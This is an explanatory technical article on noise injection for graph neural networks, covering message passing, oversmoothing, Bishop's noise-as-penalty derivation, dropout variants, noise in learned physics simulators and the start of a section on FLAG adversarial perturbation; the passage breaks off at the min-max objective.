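# Noise Injection as a Regulariser for Graph Neural Networks

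## Graph neural networks and the places where noise can enter

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for graphs, which are sets of objects, called nodes, and the connections between them. It computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining that vector with those of the node's neighbours. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, and online shops use them to recommend products. Noise injection means changing a GNN's inputs while it trains, either at random or in the direction that most harms its predictions. The usual aim is regularisation, which means lowering error on data outside the training set. Some noise is instead meant to give identical-looking nodes distinct marks so that the network can tell them apart.

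### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. In a citation graph, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations; in a molecule, they are atoms and chemical bonds. Every node has node features, the input numbers that describe it, such as word counts for a paper or the type or 3D position of an atom.

In one round of message passing, each node collects its neighbours' vectors and updates its own. One round is one layer. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Data Augmentation for Graph Machine Learning*, write a layer as two functions:

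$$m_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \text{UPDATE}\big(h_v^{(k-1)},\, m_v^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $k$ layers, $h_v^{(0)}$ is its node features, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. AGGREGATE typically ignores the order of the neighbours, as a sum or a mean does. A simple layer averages a node with its neighbours, multiplies the result by a learned matrix $W$, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

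$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{ReLU}\Big(W^{(k)} \cdot \frac{1}{|N(v)|+1} \sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

Suppose three nodes in a row, A–B–C, have features 1, 2 and 6. Setting $W$ to 1 leaves only the averaging. After one layer, A's value is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, B's is (1 + 2 + 6)/3 = 3, and C's is (2 + 6)/2 = 4. A second layer turns these into 2.25, 2.83 and 3.5. A has no edge to C, but its second-layer value depends on C's feature through B. In general, a node's value after $k$ layers can depend on the features of every node within $k$ edges of it.

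Noise spreads the same way. If C's feature increases from 6 to 6.3, B's value rises by 0.1 after one layer, and A's rises by 0.05 after two. Averaging also reduces noise. If every node receives independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in B's first-layer average has a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt{3}$.

### Node, link and graph prediction

The final vectors can serve three kinds of task. For node prediction, a classifier takes each node's vector and outputs a label, such as the subject area of a paper. For link prediction, the network scores how likely it is that an edge connects two nodes. A common method is to multiply their vectors entry by entry and pass the product to a small neural network. For graph prediction, a readout function pools all the node vectors into one, often by averaging them, and the last step uses that vector to predict a property of the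 whole graph, such as a molecule's toxicity.

The amount of training data depends on the task. A molecular dataset holds thousands of separate graphs, each with a label. A node-level task often has a single graph, with labels for some of its nodes. The unlabelled nodes still take part in message passing, so noise on an unlabelled node can change the training loss of a labelled node nearby.

### Overfitting and oversmoothing

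A network overfits when it fits peculiarities of its training data that do not recur elsewhere. Its training error keeps falling while its error on new data stalls or rises. A regulariser is a change to training meant to lower error on unseen data. One familiar regulariser is dropout, which sets random entries of the network's vectors to zero during training. Another is data augmentation, which creates plausible variants of the training examples without collecting new labels. Adding noise to the inputs is about the simplest form of augmentation.

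Oversmoothing is a separate problem, specific to networks with many layers, in which node vectors tend to become nearly identical after many rounds of message passing. In the three-node example, the gap between A and C starts at 5 and halves with every layer. After ten layers the gap is about 0.005 and all three values are near 2.86, so a classifier has almost nothing to distinguish the nodes by.

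Rusch, Bronstein and Mishra (2023), in *A Survey on Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, make the idea exact. They take a measure of how much node vectors differ, one that is zero only when all of them are equal, and say that a network oversmooths if the measure shrinks exponentially with depth. Their preferred measure is the square root of the Dirichlet energy, which adds up squared differences across edges:

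$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v}\sum_{u \in N(v)} \lVert h_v - h_u \rVert^2$$

where $n$ is the number of nodes. In the example $E$ falls from 11.3 to 2.2 to 0.5 over two layers. An older measure, the mean average distance (MAD), compares only the directions of neighbouring vectors. Rusch and colleagues distrust it, and the example makes it plain why: three positive single numbers all point the same way, so MAD is zero from the start, when the features are still 1, 2 and 6. With longer vectors it behaves better, and it remains in use.

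Researchers disagree about how much harm oversmoothing does. In *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue that averaging has been blamed for a different problem, in which vectors shrink towards zero. This is an old problem in deep networks generally and a leading cause of vanishing gradients. They split the layer into aggregation, multiplication by $W$ and activation, and measured node similarity in 128-layer networks with some of these steps removed. The measure still decayed rapidly without aggregation, but much more slowly without activation. In the example, halving each number at every layer, with no averaging, divides $E$ by four each time, yet C stays six times as large as A, so nothing has been smoothed. The size of the effect they found depends partly on their method of setting the initial weights, which suits ReLU poorly, though they point out that popular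 GNN libraries use it by default.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and More*, add that similar node vectors need not lead to bad predictions. If the nodes of each class draw together faster than the classes draw towards each other, classification gets easier. Higher Dirichlet energy need not help either, since doubling $W$ raises the energy but leaves the classes exactly as separable as before. A regulariser that keeps node vectors diverse is therefore useful only if the diversity carries information about the target.

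### Why image augmentations do not carry over

Flips and crops work for images because people know in advance that they leave the label unchanged. Node features rarely have transformations like this. In Cora and Citeseer, two small citation graphs used in many GNN papers, the features are binary bag-of-words vectors, as *OpenGraph* (2024) records. Each position stands for one word of a fixed vocabulary and holds a 1 if the paper contains that word. Reversing the vector swaps the entries for different words, so it no longer describes the same paper. Cropping it deletes words that happen to be next to each other in the list.

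Adding noise to categorical features is harder. Carbon has atomic number 6 and nitrogen 7, but no atom has atomic number 6.3. One common solution is to flip categories at random with a small probability, so the flip rate serves as the noise scale. The other common solution is to let the network turn each category into an embedding, a vector of continuous numbers, and add the noise there. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2020) use the second method for molecules in *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs*.

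Neither way guarantees that the label still applies. Swapping one atom, for example, can turn a drug into a different substance. On images, researchers can cap a perturbation at a size the eye does not notice, typically 8/255 of the pixel range. Kong and colleagues observe that no such threshold exists for node features, so researchers have to find the size of the noise by trial and error. The nodes of a graph also depend on one another, as Zhao and colleagues stress, so editing one node changes the surroundings of others. Noise can also enter through the edges. DropEdge, for instance, deletes a random share of them in each pass over the training data. The four uses described next do not alter the edges, except where a model computes them from noisy positions, such as by joining each atom to its nearest neighbours.

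### Four uses of noise

The oldest method adds plain random noise to the node features, drawn afresh at each training step, and computes the loss against the original label. At test time the features are clean. Training on many slightly different inputs with the same label pushes the network towards predictions that small changes in the input do not affect.

Adversarial perturbation replaces random noise with a calculated change to the features. Backpropagation, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, can also compute it with respect to the features, and a small step along that gradient raises the loss. The network then trains on the perturbed features with the label unchanged. The main example is FLAG (Free Large-scale Adversarial Augmentation on Graphs), a method by Kong and colleagues. Here too, no noise is added at test time, at least when the goal is clean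 accuracy, meaning accuracy on unmodified test data.

Noise injection with a denoising loss changes the training target as well as the input. *Simple GNN Regularisation for 3D Molecular Property Prediction & Beyond* (Godwin, Schaarschmidt et al., 2021) describes Noisy Nodes, a method that corrupts the input features and trains the network both to make the original prediction and to correct the noise at every node. The total loss is the original loss plus a constant times the denoising loss. If the dataset already gives a target position for each atom, the network learns to predict the displacement from the noisy position to that target. For example, an atom that starts at 1.0 along some axis and should end at 1.5 has a target displacement of 0.5. If noise moves its starting point to 1.2, the target displacement becomes 0.3. If the dataset has no target positions, the clean input is the target.

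Random node features work differently, by letting a GNN distinguish nodes that would otherwise get the same vector. Suppose one graph is a ring of three nodes, another is a ring of six, and all the nodes have the same feature. Every node has two identical neighbours, so message passing gives every node in both rings the same vector, however many layers it runs. More generally, ordinary GNNs can distinguish only graphs that the 1-WL test, a colour-refinement procedure for comparing graphs, can also distinguish. Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2020), in *Random Features Strengthen Graph Neural Networks*, append a random number to each node's features. In the ring of three, three steps along the edges can lead back to the starting node, so its own number turns up again after three steps. In the ring of six, three steps never lead back to the start. A GNN can therefore tell the rings apart by whether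 the numbers match, regardless of their particular values.

That information is available only while the random numbers are present, so they must also be used at test time and drawn afresh for each run. As Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues (2020) describe in *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization*, this makes the output a random variable. Its distribution does not depend on how the nodes are numbered, but a single prediction can vary from one draw to the next.

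| Use of noise | What changes in the input | Training target | Noise at test time | What the network should do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random noise | Features shift at random, or categories flip | Unchanged | No | Ignore it |
| Adversarial perturbation (FLAG) | Features or their embeddings shift so as to raise the loss | Unchanged | No | Ignore it |
| Noise plus denoising loss (Noisy Nodes) | Features or 3D positions shift at random, or categories flip | Extra target at each node; displacements corrected for the noise | No | Undo it |
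| Random node features | Each node gains random numbers; its own features stay | Unchanged | Yes | Use it to tell nodes apart |

The last column matters most. Plain noise, adversarial perturbation and denoising usually train a network to ignore or undo the noise, whereas random node features help only if the network uses them. This distinction is not always clear. If all nodes start with the same feature, plain additive noise also gives each node a distinct value, and the network could learn to rely on these values during training, which it would then lose at test time.

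### Benchmarks and metrics

Most of the evidence about these methods comes from the *Open Graph Benchmark* (OGB; Hu, Fey and colleagues, 2020), a set of public datasets with fixed training, validation and test splits. The prefix of a dataset's name gives the task: ogbn for nodes, ogbl for links and ogbg for whole graphs. PCQM4M comes from a later, larger collection, *OGB-LSC* (2021).

| Dataset | Nodes and edges | Node features | What to predict | Metric |
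|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-arxiv | Computer science papers, citations | Averaged word embeddings | One of 40 subject areas | Accuracy |
| ogbn-products | Amazon products, joint purchases | Compressed bag-of-words | One of 47 categories | Accuracy |
| ogbn-proteins | Proteins, biological associations | None | 112 protein functions | ROC-AUC |
| ogbl-ddi | Drugs, interactions | None | Further interactions | Hits@20 |
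| ogbl-collab | Authors, collaborations | Averaged word embeddings | Later collaborations | Hits@50 |
| ogbg-molhiv | Atoms, bonds | Nine atom descriptors | Whether a molecule inhibits HIV | ROC-AUC |
| ogbg-molpcba | Atoms, bonds | Nine atom descriptors | 128 biological activities | Average precision |
| PCQM4M | Atoms, bonds | Atom descriptors, no 3D positions | An energy gap between electron orbitals | Mean absolute error |

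Two of these graphs, ogbn-proteins and ogbl-ddi, have no node features, so any feature noise acts on substitutes chosen by the modeller. The usual substitute is the average of the features on a node's edges in ogbn-proteins and a learned vector for each drug in ogbl-ddi.

Hu and colleagues chose splits that make the test data differ from the training data. In ogbn-products, the best-selling 8% of products are for training, the next 2% for validation and the remaining 90% for testing. In ogbn-arxiv, the test papers are newer than the training papers, and in the two ogbg datasets, the test molecules have different structural frameworks from the training molecules. These splits leave a regulariser more room to improve test performance than a random split would. The older citation graphs, with 2,700 to 20,000 nodes, are a weaker test because, as Hu and colleagues note, different GNNs get statistically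 almost identical scores on them.

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. ROC-AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Average precision also measures ranking, but negatives ranked near the top lower it much more. If a list of 100 molecules contains one active molecule and the model ranks it fifth, ROC-AUC is 95/99, or 0.96, while average precision is 1/5, or 0.20. This makes average precision suitable for ogbg-molpcba, where only 1.4% of the labels are positive.

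Hits@K is the share of true edges that rank K-th or better against a large sample of random false edges, about 100,000 in ogbl-ddi and ogbl-collab. Mean absolute error is the average absolute difference between predicted and true values, measured in electronvolts for PCQM4M, and is the only one of these metrics for which lower is better.

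## Random noise on the inputs: the penalty it creates and how to set it

Training on noisy inputs has nearly the same effect as training on clean inputs with a particular penalty added to the loss. The penalty is easier to reason about than the noise, and it explains why a noise scale that suits one network can do almost nothing in another, and why random noise is a poor substitute for deliberately harmful changes.

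### Bishop's penalty

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived the penalty for ordinary neural networks. Take a network with one output $y(x)$, a target $t$ and the squared loss $(y(x)-t)^2$. At every training step, add to each input $x_i$ an independent random number with mean zero and variance $s^2$. If the noise is small, the output shifts by roughly the sum of each noise value times the slope $\partial y/\partial x_i$. Now square the error and average over the noise. Terms that contain a noise value only once vanish, because its mean is zero, and the squares remain:

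$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y(x+\xi)-t)^2\big] \approx (y(x)-t)^2 + s^2 \sum_i \Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2$$

The full expansion has one more term, the curvature of $y$ times the error $y(x)-t$. Bishop showed that this term drops out at the minimum, because the output there equals the average target for each input, up to a correction of order $s^2$, and errors around an average themselves average to zero.

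The remaining term is a Tikhonov regulariser, which penalises large derivatives of the function. In linear regression the derivatives are the weights, so the penalty is $s^2\lVert w\rVert^2$ per training example. This is ridge regression, the linear form of weight decay, and *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) notes that the equivalence is exact in this case.

Bishop therefore proposed minimising the penalty directly instead of adding noise. *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics* (2022) gives a practical reason to do so in reservoir computers, which are recurrent networks in which only the output layer is trained. Changing the noise scale there requires recomputing the network's features, but changing the penalty strength only requires rescaling an existing matrix. For a GNN trained by gradient descent, adding noise usually takes less compute, because it needs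 one random draw per feature, while the penalty needs the derivative of every output with respect to every feature that can affect it.

### The graph case

In a GNN, one node's features enter the predictions for many nodes. To see what this does to the penalty, leave out the activation functions. All the layers then collapse into one propagation matrix $S$ and one weight vector $w$, and the prediction for node $v$ is

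$$f_v = \sum_u S_{vu}\, x_u^\top w$$

where $x_u$ holds the features of node $u$ and $S_{vu}$ is the weight with which they reach $v$. Independent noise $\varepsilon_u$ on every node adds $\sum_u S_{vu}\,\varepsilon_u^\top w$ to the prediction. This has mean zero and variance $s^2 \lVert w\rVert^2 \sum_u S_{vu}^2$. Summed over all nodes, the expected squared loss is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_v (\tilde f_v - y_v)^2 = \sum_v (f_v-y_v)^2 + s^2\,\lVert w\rVert^2 \sum_{v,u} S_{vu}^2$$

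where $\tilde f_v$ is the noisy prediction and $y_v$ the label. The equation holds for noise of any size. Neighbouring nodes share some of their noise, so their errors are correlated, but that has no effect on the expected value of a sum. If only some nodes have labels, only their rows of $S$ count.

With $s = 0.1$ and $\lVert w\rVert^2 = 4$, the penalty for an isolated node is 0.01 × 1 × 4 = 0.04, because the only nonzero entry in its row of $S$ is 1. For a node that averages over four nodes, including itself, the four entries are each 1/4, their squares add up to 1/4, and the penalty is 0.01. If the node sums over the four instead, the squares add up to 4 and the penalty is 0.16.

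For a node with four inputs, the same noise scale gives a penalty 16 times as large under sum aggregation as under mean aggregation. Under mean aggregation, $s$ has to double to 0.2 to match the isolated node's penalty of 0.04. Additional averaging layers weaken the noise further. In the three-node row A–B–C, the squared entries of $S$ add up to 3 without aggregation, 1.33 after one averaging layer and 1.10 after two.

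In this linear model, input noise has the same effect as weight decay, and the graph determines only how much weight decay a given noise level is equivalent to. Any further effect of noise in a real GNN must come from the non-linear layers or the loss.

### The worst case for one node

Suppose instead that somebody chooses the changes and may move every feature by at most $e$. To shift the prediction for node $v$ as far as possible, they move feature $j$ of node $u$ by $e$ in the direction given by the sign of $S_{vu}w_j$. Every term then has the same sign, and the total shift is

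$$\max |\tilde f_v - f_v| = e \,\sum_u |S_{vu}| \; \sum_j |w_j|$$

This contains the row sum of $S$, where the random case has the sum of squares. For mean aggregation the row sum is 1 however many neighbours the node has, so averaging gives no protection at all. Let $w$ have four entries of size 1, which makes both its squared norm and its 1-norm (the sum of absolute values) equal to 4:

| Node | Penalty from random noise, $s=0.1$ | Typical random shift | Worst-case shift, $e=0.1$ |
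|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Mean over four nodes | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Sum over four nodes | 0.16 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The typical shift is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the penalty. Comparing it with the worst case is fair if the random noise moves each feature up or down by exactly 0.1, because the noise's standard deviation is then also 0.1. With equal weights, the worst case is $\sqrt{md}$ times the typical shift for $m$ nodes and $d$ features. For 10 nodes and 100 features, this factor is about 32.

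The squared loss magnifies the difference between random and worst-case noise. If the prediction misses its label by 0.5, the loss is 0.25. Random noise under mean aggregation raises it to 0.26 on average, while the worst case raises it to (0.5 + 0.4)² = 0.81. Gradient-chosen noise such as FLAG's is meant to approach the worst case, but it usually has to raise the loss of many nodes at once, and a change to a shared neighbour that raises one node's loss may lower another's.

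Other kinds of aggregation fall in between. The graph convolutional network (GCN), an early and still common GNN, divides each entry by the square roots of both nodes' degrees. A centre with three leaves then has a row sum of 1.31, so the worst case is somewhat larger than under plain averaging. Some defences work on the weights, the other factor in the formula. Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, links a GNN's expected robustness against feature attacks to how close its weight matrices are to orthonormal.

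### Where the algebra stops holding

With activation functions, the slope $\partial f_v/\partial x_{uj}$ replaces the product $S_{vu}w_j$, and the penalty becomes an approximation for small noise. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) likewise describes the effect of Gaussian noise in neural networks as a Tikhonov-type penalty on first derivatives. The approximation can fail even at modest noise levels. A ReLU unit whose input is −0.05 has slope zero, so Bishop's formula assigns it no penalty, yet noise with standard deviation 0.1 on that input switches the unit on 31% of the time. Networks with attention compute the entries of $S$ from the features, so noise changes the averaging weights as well as the values averaged.

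Bishop also assumed a large dataset and a network flexible enough to reach the average target everywhere. A citation graph with a handful of labelled nodes per class is far from that. A flexible network can fit each label closely, and the curvature term need not cancel as it does in the derivation. (In ReLU networks the curvature is zero except at the kinks, so this matters less than it might.)

Most node classifiers use cross-entropy, not squared loss. Bishop's version for a yes-or-no output $y$ divides the squared slope of $y$ by $y(1-y)$. Rewritten for the score $a$ that goes into the final sigmoid, the penalty is

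$$\frac{s^2}{2}\; y(1-y) \sum_i \Big(\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2$$

For a prediction of 0.5, $y(1-y)$ is 0.25, and for a prediction of 0.99 it is about 0.01. Training can therefore lower this penalty either by flattening the network's response or by making its predictions more confident. Weight decay encourages only the flatter response. More confident predictions may not be desirable when some of the labels are wrong.

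### What aggregation does to noise that is already there

A related body of work starts from noise in the data and asks how much of it a GNN removes without any special training. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View on Graph Neural Networks as Graph Signal Denoising*, showed that the aggregation steps of GCN and several other GNNs approximately solve a denoising problem:

$$\min_F \; \lVert F - X\rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{tr}(F^\top L F)$$

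$X$ holds the observed features and $F$ the cleaned ones. The first term keeps $F$ near $X$. The second, which uses a matrix $L$ built from the edges, is a form of the Dirichlet energy. The balance between the terms depends on details of the layer. According to *Understanding Graph Neural Networks from Graph Signal Denoising Perspectives* (2020), which assumes small noise, a GCN layer can denoise as well as smooth because it adds each node to its own neighbourhood before normalising. The paper's test used Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.01 on Cora and CiteSeer.

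Liu, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *How Powerful is Implicit Denoising in Graph Neural Networks*, worked out how much noise survives. Their central quantity is the one in the penalty above, the sum of squared entries in a row of $S$. If the row adds up to 1, this sum lies between $1/n$, when a node draws equally on all $n$ nodes, and 1, when it draws on a single node. They multiply the largest such sum in the graph by $n$ and call the result the connectivity factor $\tau$, which runs from 1 to $n$. (Their propagation matrix mixes many powers of the averaging matrix, so its rows add up to slightly less than 1, and they correct for this.)

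Liu and colleagues compare four isolated nodes, a star of four, a complete graph of four and a ring of eight. Isolated nodes keep all their noise. Among the connected graphs of four, the complete graph denoises better than the star, because the star's centre dominates the leaves' averages. They also conclude that larger graphs denoise better, but this requires enough layers. With one layer of plain averaging, the worst-placed node keeps 1/2 of the noise variance in the star, 1/4 in the complete graph and 1/3 in a ring of any size. Their main theorem assumes that $\tau/n$ goes to zero as the graph grows, which does not happen in a sparse graph with a fixed number of layers.

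Liu and colleagues bound the remaining squared noise, summed over all nodes and all $d$ features, by a term of order $\tau \log n/n$. This bound needs care because, on a complete graph with plain averaging, each of the $nd$ entries keeps a variance of $s^2/n$, so the sum stays near $ds^2$ at any graph size. The decline with $n$ does hold for single entries. *Graph Adversarial Diffusion Convolution* (2024) also draws on graph size, connectivity and expansion order, the same three quantities used in this bound.

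Implicit denoising is useful, but it also weakens the regularising effect of injected noise, because the layers average away part of the noise first. Adding noise to the hidden vectors after the last aggregation avoids this, and in the linear model it gives the full penalty of $s^2\lVert w\rVert^2$ per node. Averaging also removes real differences between neighbours, so how well it denoises depends on how similar the neighbours are.

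### Choosing and applying the noise

As outlined earlier, each training step adds fresh noise to the features of every node, labelled or not, and keeps the original labels. Validation and testing use clean features, and the noise scale is the one that gives the best validation performance.

Drawing new noise on each training pass matters because Bishop's derivation averages over the noise, and training approximates that average only if the values change between passes. If the noise stays fixed, the network trains on one slightly corrupted dataset and can fit the corruption like any other peculiarity of the data.

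For continuous features, Gaussian noise is the usual choice, and its standard deviation should be a fraction of each feature's spread. Noise of 0.1 is large for a feature that varies by 0.2 and negligible for one that varies by 100. Standardising each feature to a standard deviation of 1 first makes it possible to use the same noise level for all of them. The right level also depends on the aggregation, the node degrees and the network's depth, so it is sensible to search over several powers of ten.

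Most entries in a binary word vector are zero, so random flips mostly add false words. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 words and a paper contains 20 of them. Flipping each entry with a probability of 1% deletes 0.2 words on average and adds 9.8 false ones, so even this low rate makes half as many changes as the paper has words. Masking avoids the problem because it only turns ones into zeros. Separate flip rates for ones and zeros also work. For atom types and other categories, a special "masked" category can replace the random flip.

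When noise of fixed size is added to learned embeddings, training can shrink the penalty without changing the predictions. For example, if all the embeddings become ten times as large and the next layer's weights a tenth as large, the penalty becomes a hundred times smaller. Normalising the embeddings, or scaling the noise to their current spread, prevents this.

### Dropping features, nodes, edges and messages

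Dropout is noise too, but it multiplies where Gaussian noise adds. With drop rate $p$, it sets a value $x$ to zero with probability $p$ and otherwise scales it up to $x/(1-p)$, so that the average is still $x$. At $p = 0.5$, a 2 becomes either 0 or 4. The variance is $x^2 p/(1-p)$, and in the linear GNN the penalty for node $v$ becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_u S_{vu}^2 \sum_j x_{uj}^2\, w_j^2$$

Larger features now get more noise and zeros stay zero, which suits sparse word vectors. For logistic regression, *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* derives a similar penalty with the factor $y(1-y)$, so confident predictions lower this penalty too.

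On graphs there are more things to drop. *DropMessage* (2022) puts the options into one scheme by looking at the message matrix, which has a row for each directed edge and a column for each feature. All the methods mask entries of this matrix, and they differ in which entries share a random draw:

| Method | What one random draw removes |
|---|---|
| Dropout | One feature of one node, from every message the node sends |
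| DropNode | All features of one node, from every message it sends |
| DropEdge | All features, from the messages along one edge |
| DropMessage | One feature, from one message |

*DropMessage* also proves that unbiased dropping, in which the average message stays the same, adds a regularisation term to the training objective.

DropNode penalises reliance on single nodes because all of a node's features share one random draw, whereas dropout penalises reliance on single features. For a node with features (1, 1), weights (1, 1) and a drop rate of 0.5, the node adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty under dropout and (1 + 1)² = 4 under DropNode, before multiplying by $S_{vu}^2$. With weights (1, −1), it still adds 2 under dropout but nothing under DropNode, because its weighted features sum to zero.

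GRAND (graph random neural network), a 2020 method for graphs with few labels, combines DropNode with a consistency loss. It runs the network several times with different nodes dropped, averages the predicted class probabilities for each node, sharpens this average towards the likeliest class, and penalises the distance between each prediction and the sharpened average. This loss uses no labels, so it applies to every node in the graph. In the linear model, without the sharpening, the expected squared gap between two such predictions is exactly twice the noise variance. The consistency loss therefore extends the noise penalty to the unlabelled nodes, which are the great majority in a typical citation benchmark.

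### Noise in learned physics simulators

Learned physics simulators now routinely use plain noise, though not mainly to prevent overfitting. *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues, 2020) trained GNNs to simulate water, sand and a viscous material called goop. Each particle is a node, with edges to all particles within a fixed radius. The network predicts each particle's acceleration from its last five velocities, and a simple update rule uses the acceleration to compute a new velocity and position.

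The network is trained on single steps from correct states, but in a simulation, or rollout, it takes its own output as input for hundreds or thousands of steps. Small errors move the particles into arrangements that never occurred in training, where the network makes larger errors, which move the particles further still from the training data. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues add noise to the training inputs so that they resemble these slightly wrong states. The noise is a random walk, in which each input velocity has the previous velocity's noise plus a new draw, so it builds up much as errors do in a rollout. They then adjust the positions to agree with the noisy velocities. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.0003, in a container about 1 unit wide.

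In *Learning Mesh-Based Simulation with Graph Networks*, Pfaff, Fortunato and colleagues (2020) add noise to the inputs of MeshGraphNets, a simulator for cloth, solids and fluids on meshes, and correct the training target for that noise, as in Noisy Nodes. This differs from ordinary noise regularisation, which leaves the target unchanged. In their example, a node should move from 2 to 3. If noise shifts its start to 2.1, the target velocity drops from 1 to 0.9 so that the node still reaches 3.

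Bishop's algebra shows why this stabilises a rollout. If one step is $x \to x + g(x)$, where $g$ is the predicted change, an error $\delta$ in $x$ becomes roughly $(1+g'(x))\,\delta$ after the step. With the adjusted target, small noise adds the penalty $s^2(1+g'(x))^2$, which grows with the size of the factor that multiplies errors. With an unadjusted target, the penalty is $s^2 g'(x)^2$, which favours a factor of 1, so old errors persist while new ones arrive. Small differences in this factor compound over a long rollout. Over 400 steps, a factor of 1.01 multiplies an error by about 53, and a factor of 0.99 shrinks it to about 2% of its size.

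The noise introduces bias. A node that really starts at 2.1 may not end at 3, so the training target is slightly wrong physically. This would explain why noise hurts single-step accuracy, and it means the noise has to stay small compared with real differences between states.

When the network predicts acceleration, no training target can correct both the next position and the next velocity for the noise. Pfaff and colleagues give the example of successive positions 1.4, 2 and 3, for which the true acceleration is 0.4. Adding noise of 0.1 to the middle position moves it to 2.1 and raises the latest velocity from 0.6 to 0.7. An acceleration of 0.2 then gives the right next position, but a velocity of 0.9 instead of 1. An acceleration of 0.3 gives the right velocity, but a position of 3.1 instead of 3. For cloth, they got the best results by weighting the position-correcting target at 10% and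 the velocity-correcting target at 90%, which gives 0.29 in this example. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues likewise found that correcting the position instead of the velocity made their simulator worse.

Their other ablations, all on goop, are consistent with the theory. Rollout error was lowest at an intermediate noise scale, while one-step error rose steadily with noise. Random-walk noise gave better rollouts than noise on the last velocity only, the same noise on all five velocities, or independent noise on each. Recomputing the edges after adding noise made no difference.

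To choose the noise scale, Pfaff and colleagues tried two values per factor of ten around the model's one-step error. Their final settings range from about the trained model's one-step error, for a simple flag, to around 30 times that error, for air flowing past a wing, so it is worth searching further above that error than below it. Noise did not make up for a weak architecture, as a GCN trained with the same noise still gave unstable rollouts on the wing data.

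### Simulator noise in 2025 and 2026

The 2020 recipe is still in use. *Differentiable graph neural network simulator for forward and inverse modeling* (2025) applies random-walk noise to landslide-like flows, with a standard deviation of 0.067 m/s based on the spread of velocities in the training data, and credits the original work with a tenfold cut in rollout error. *Differentiable Graph Neural Network Simulator for the Back-Analysis of Post-Liquefaction Residual Strength* (2026) does the same, with separate noise scales for its large and small simulations. The idea also works without simulated target data. *Physics-informed MeshGraphNets (PI-MGNs)* (2024) trains on the governing equation and adds noise to the current state only in the network's input, not in the equation.

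A recent measurement comes from Bazzi, Cardinaux and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Coarsening for Multigrid Graph Neural Surrogates*, who varied the noise for a bending beam:

| Noise scale | Rollout error | One-step error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1903 | 0.000278 |
| 0.0002 | 0.2857 | 0.000330 |
| 0.002 | 0.0398 | 0.000427 |
| 0.02 | 0.1994 | 0.000700 |

The best noise setting cuts rollout error almost fivefold but raises one-step error by about half, so tuning on one-step error would have led to choosing no noise. Unexpectedly, the 0.0002 row is worse than no noise. This may be chance, since the table gives no spread between runs, and in the same group's MeshGraphNets runs on another dataset the standard deviation was about a third of the mean. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the almost fivefold drop in rollout error.

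Whether noise helps also depends on the length of the rollout. *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates* (2025) tested noise in neural models of shallow-water flow. Noise gave moderately low error on very long rollouts but made shorter ones less accurate, especially in models with built-in physical constraints. Of these constrained models, the one without noise was more precise for the first 25 hours of simulated time.

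*Walking the Score Manifold* (2026) tests the effects of noise and target correction separately, though in a model of fluid images, not a GNN. It compares training without noise, with noise and uncorrected targets, and with noise and corrected targets. Noise with corrected targets was the most stable over 64 frames, as expected from the error factor above.

The main objection to the recipe is that a simulator's real errors are not independent. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a graph simulator for granular materials, argues that the model's own errors are correlated across space and time, so input noise only partly closes the gap between training and use. Message passing averages out much of the independent noise but not the errors that neighbouring nodes share. For a node that averages over four nodes, independent noise with $s = 0.1$ gave a linear penalty of 0.01. If all four nodes carry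 the same error, the penalty is 0.04.

*TRACE* therefore adds a second stage of training on the model's own mistakes. The simulator runs for a while without computing gradients, drifts from the correct trajectory, and is then trained on its errors over the following steps. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues considered a short version of this in 2020, but judged that it needed more computation than noise and might generalise less well to long sequences. *Predicting Sparse Observables in Parameterized Unsteady Flows Using Coarse-Mesh Graph Neural Networks* (2026) combines the two by training over several steps of the model's own predictions and adding Gaussian noise at each step. The noise is multiplied by a random factor between 0 and 1, so the amount added on top of the model's own errors varies from almost none to the full amount.

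## Adversarial feature perturbations: the FLAG procedure and its results

Random noise seldom points in the direction that most increases the loss. Adversarial training searches for that direction at every training step and trains the network on the perturbed inputs it finds. Researchers developed it to defend image classifiers against attackers, and there it usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs. On graphs it often raises that accuracy, and the main example is FLAG, the method of Kong and colleagues. Most of FLAG's gains on the OGB datasets are too large to be explained by chance. It is less certain how much of them comes from the adversarial direction and how much from adding noise of any kind.

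### The min-max objective

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss with the loss under the worst permitted change to the input:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

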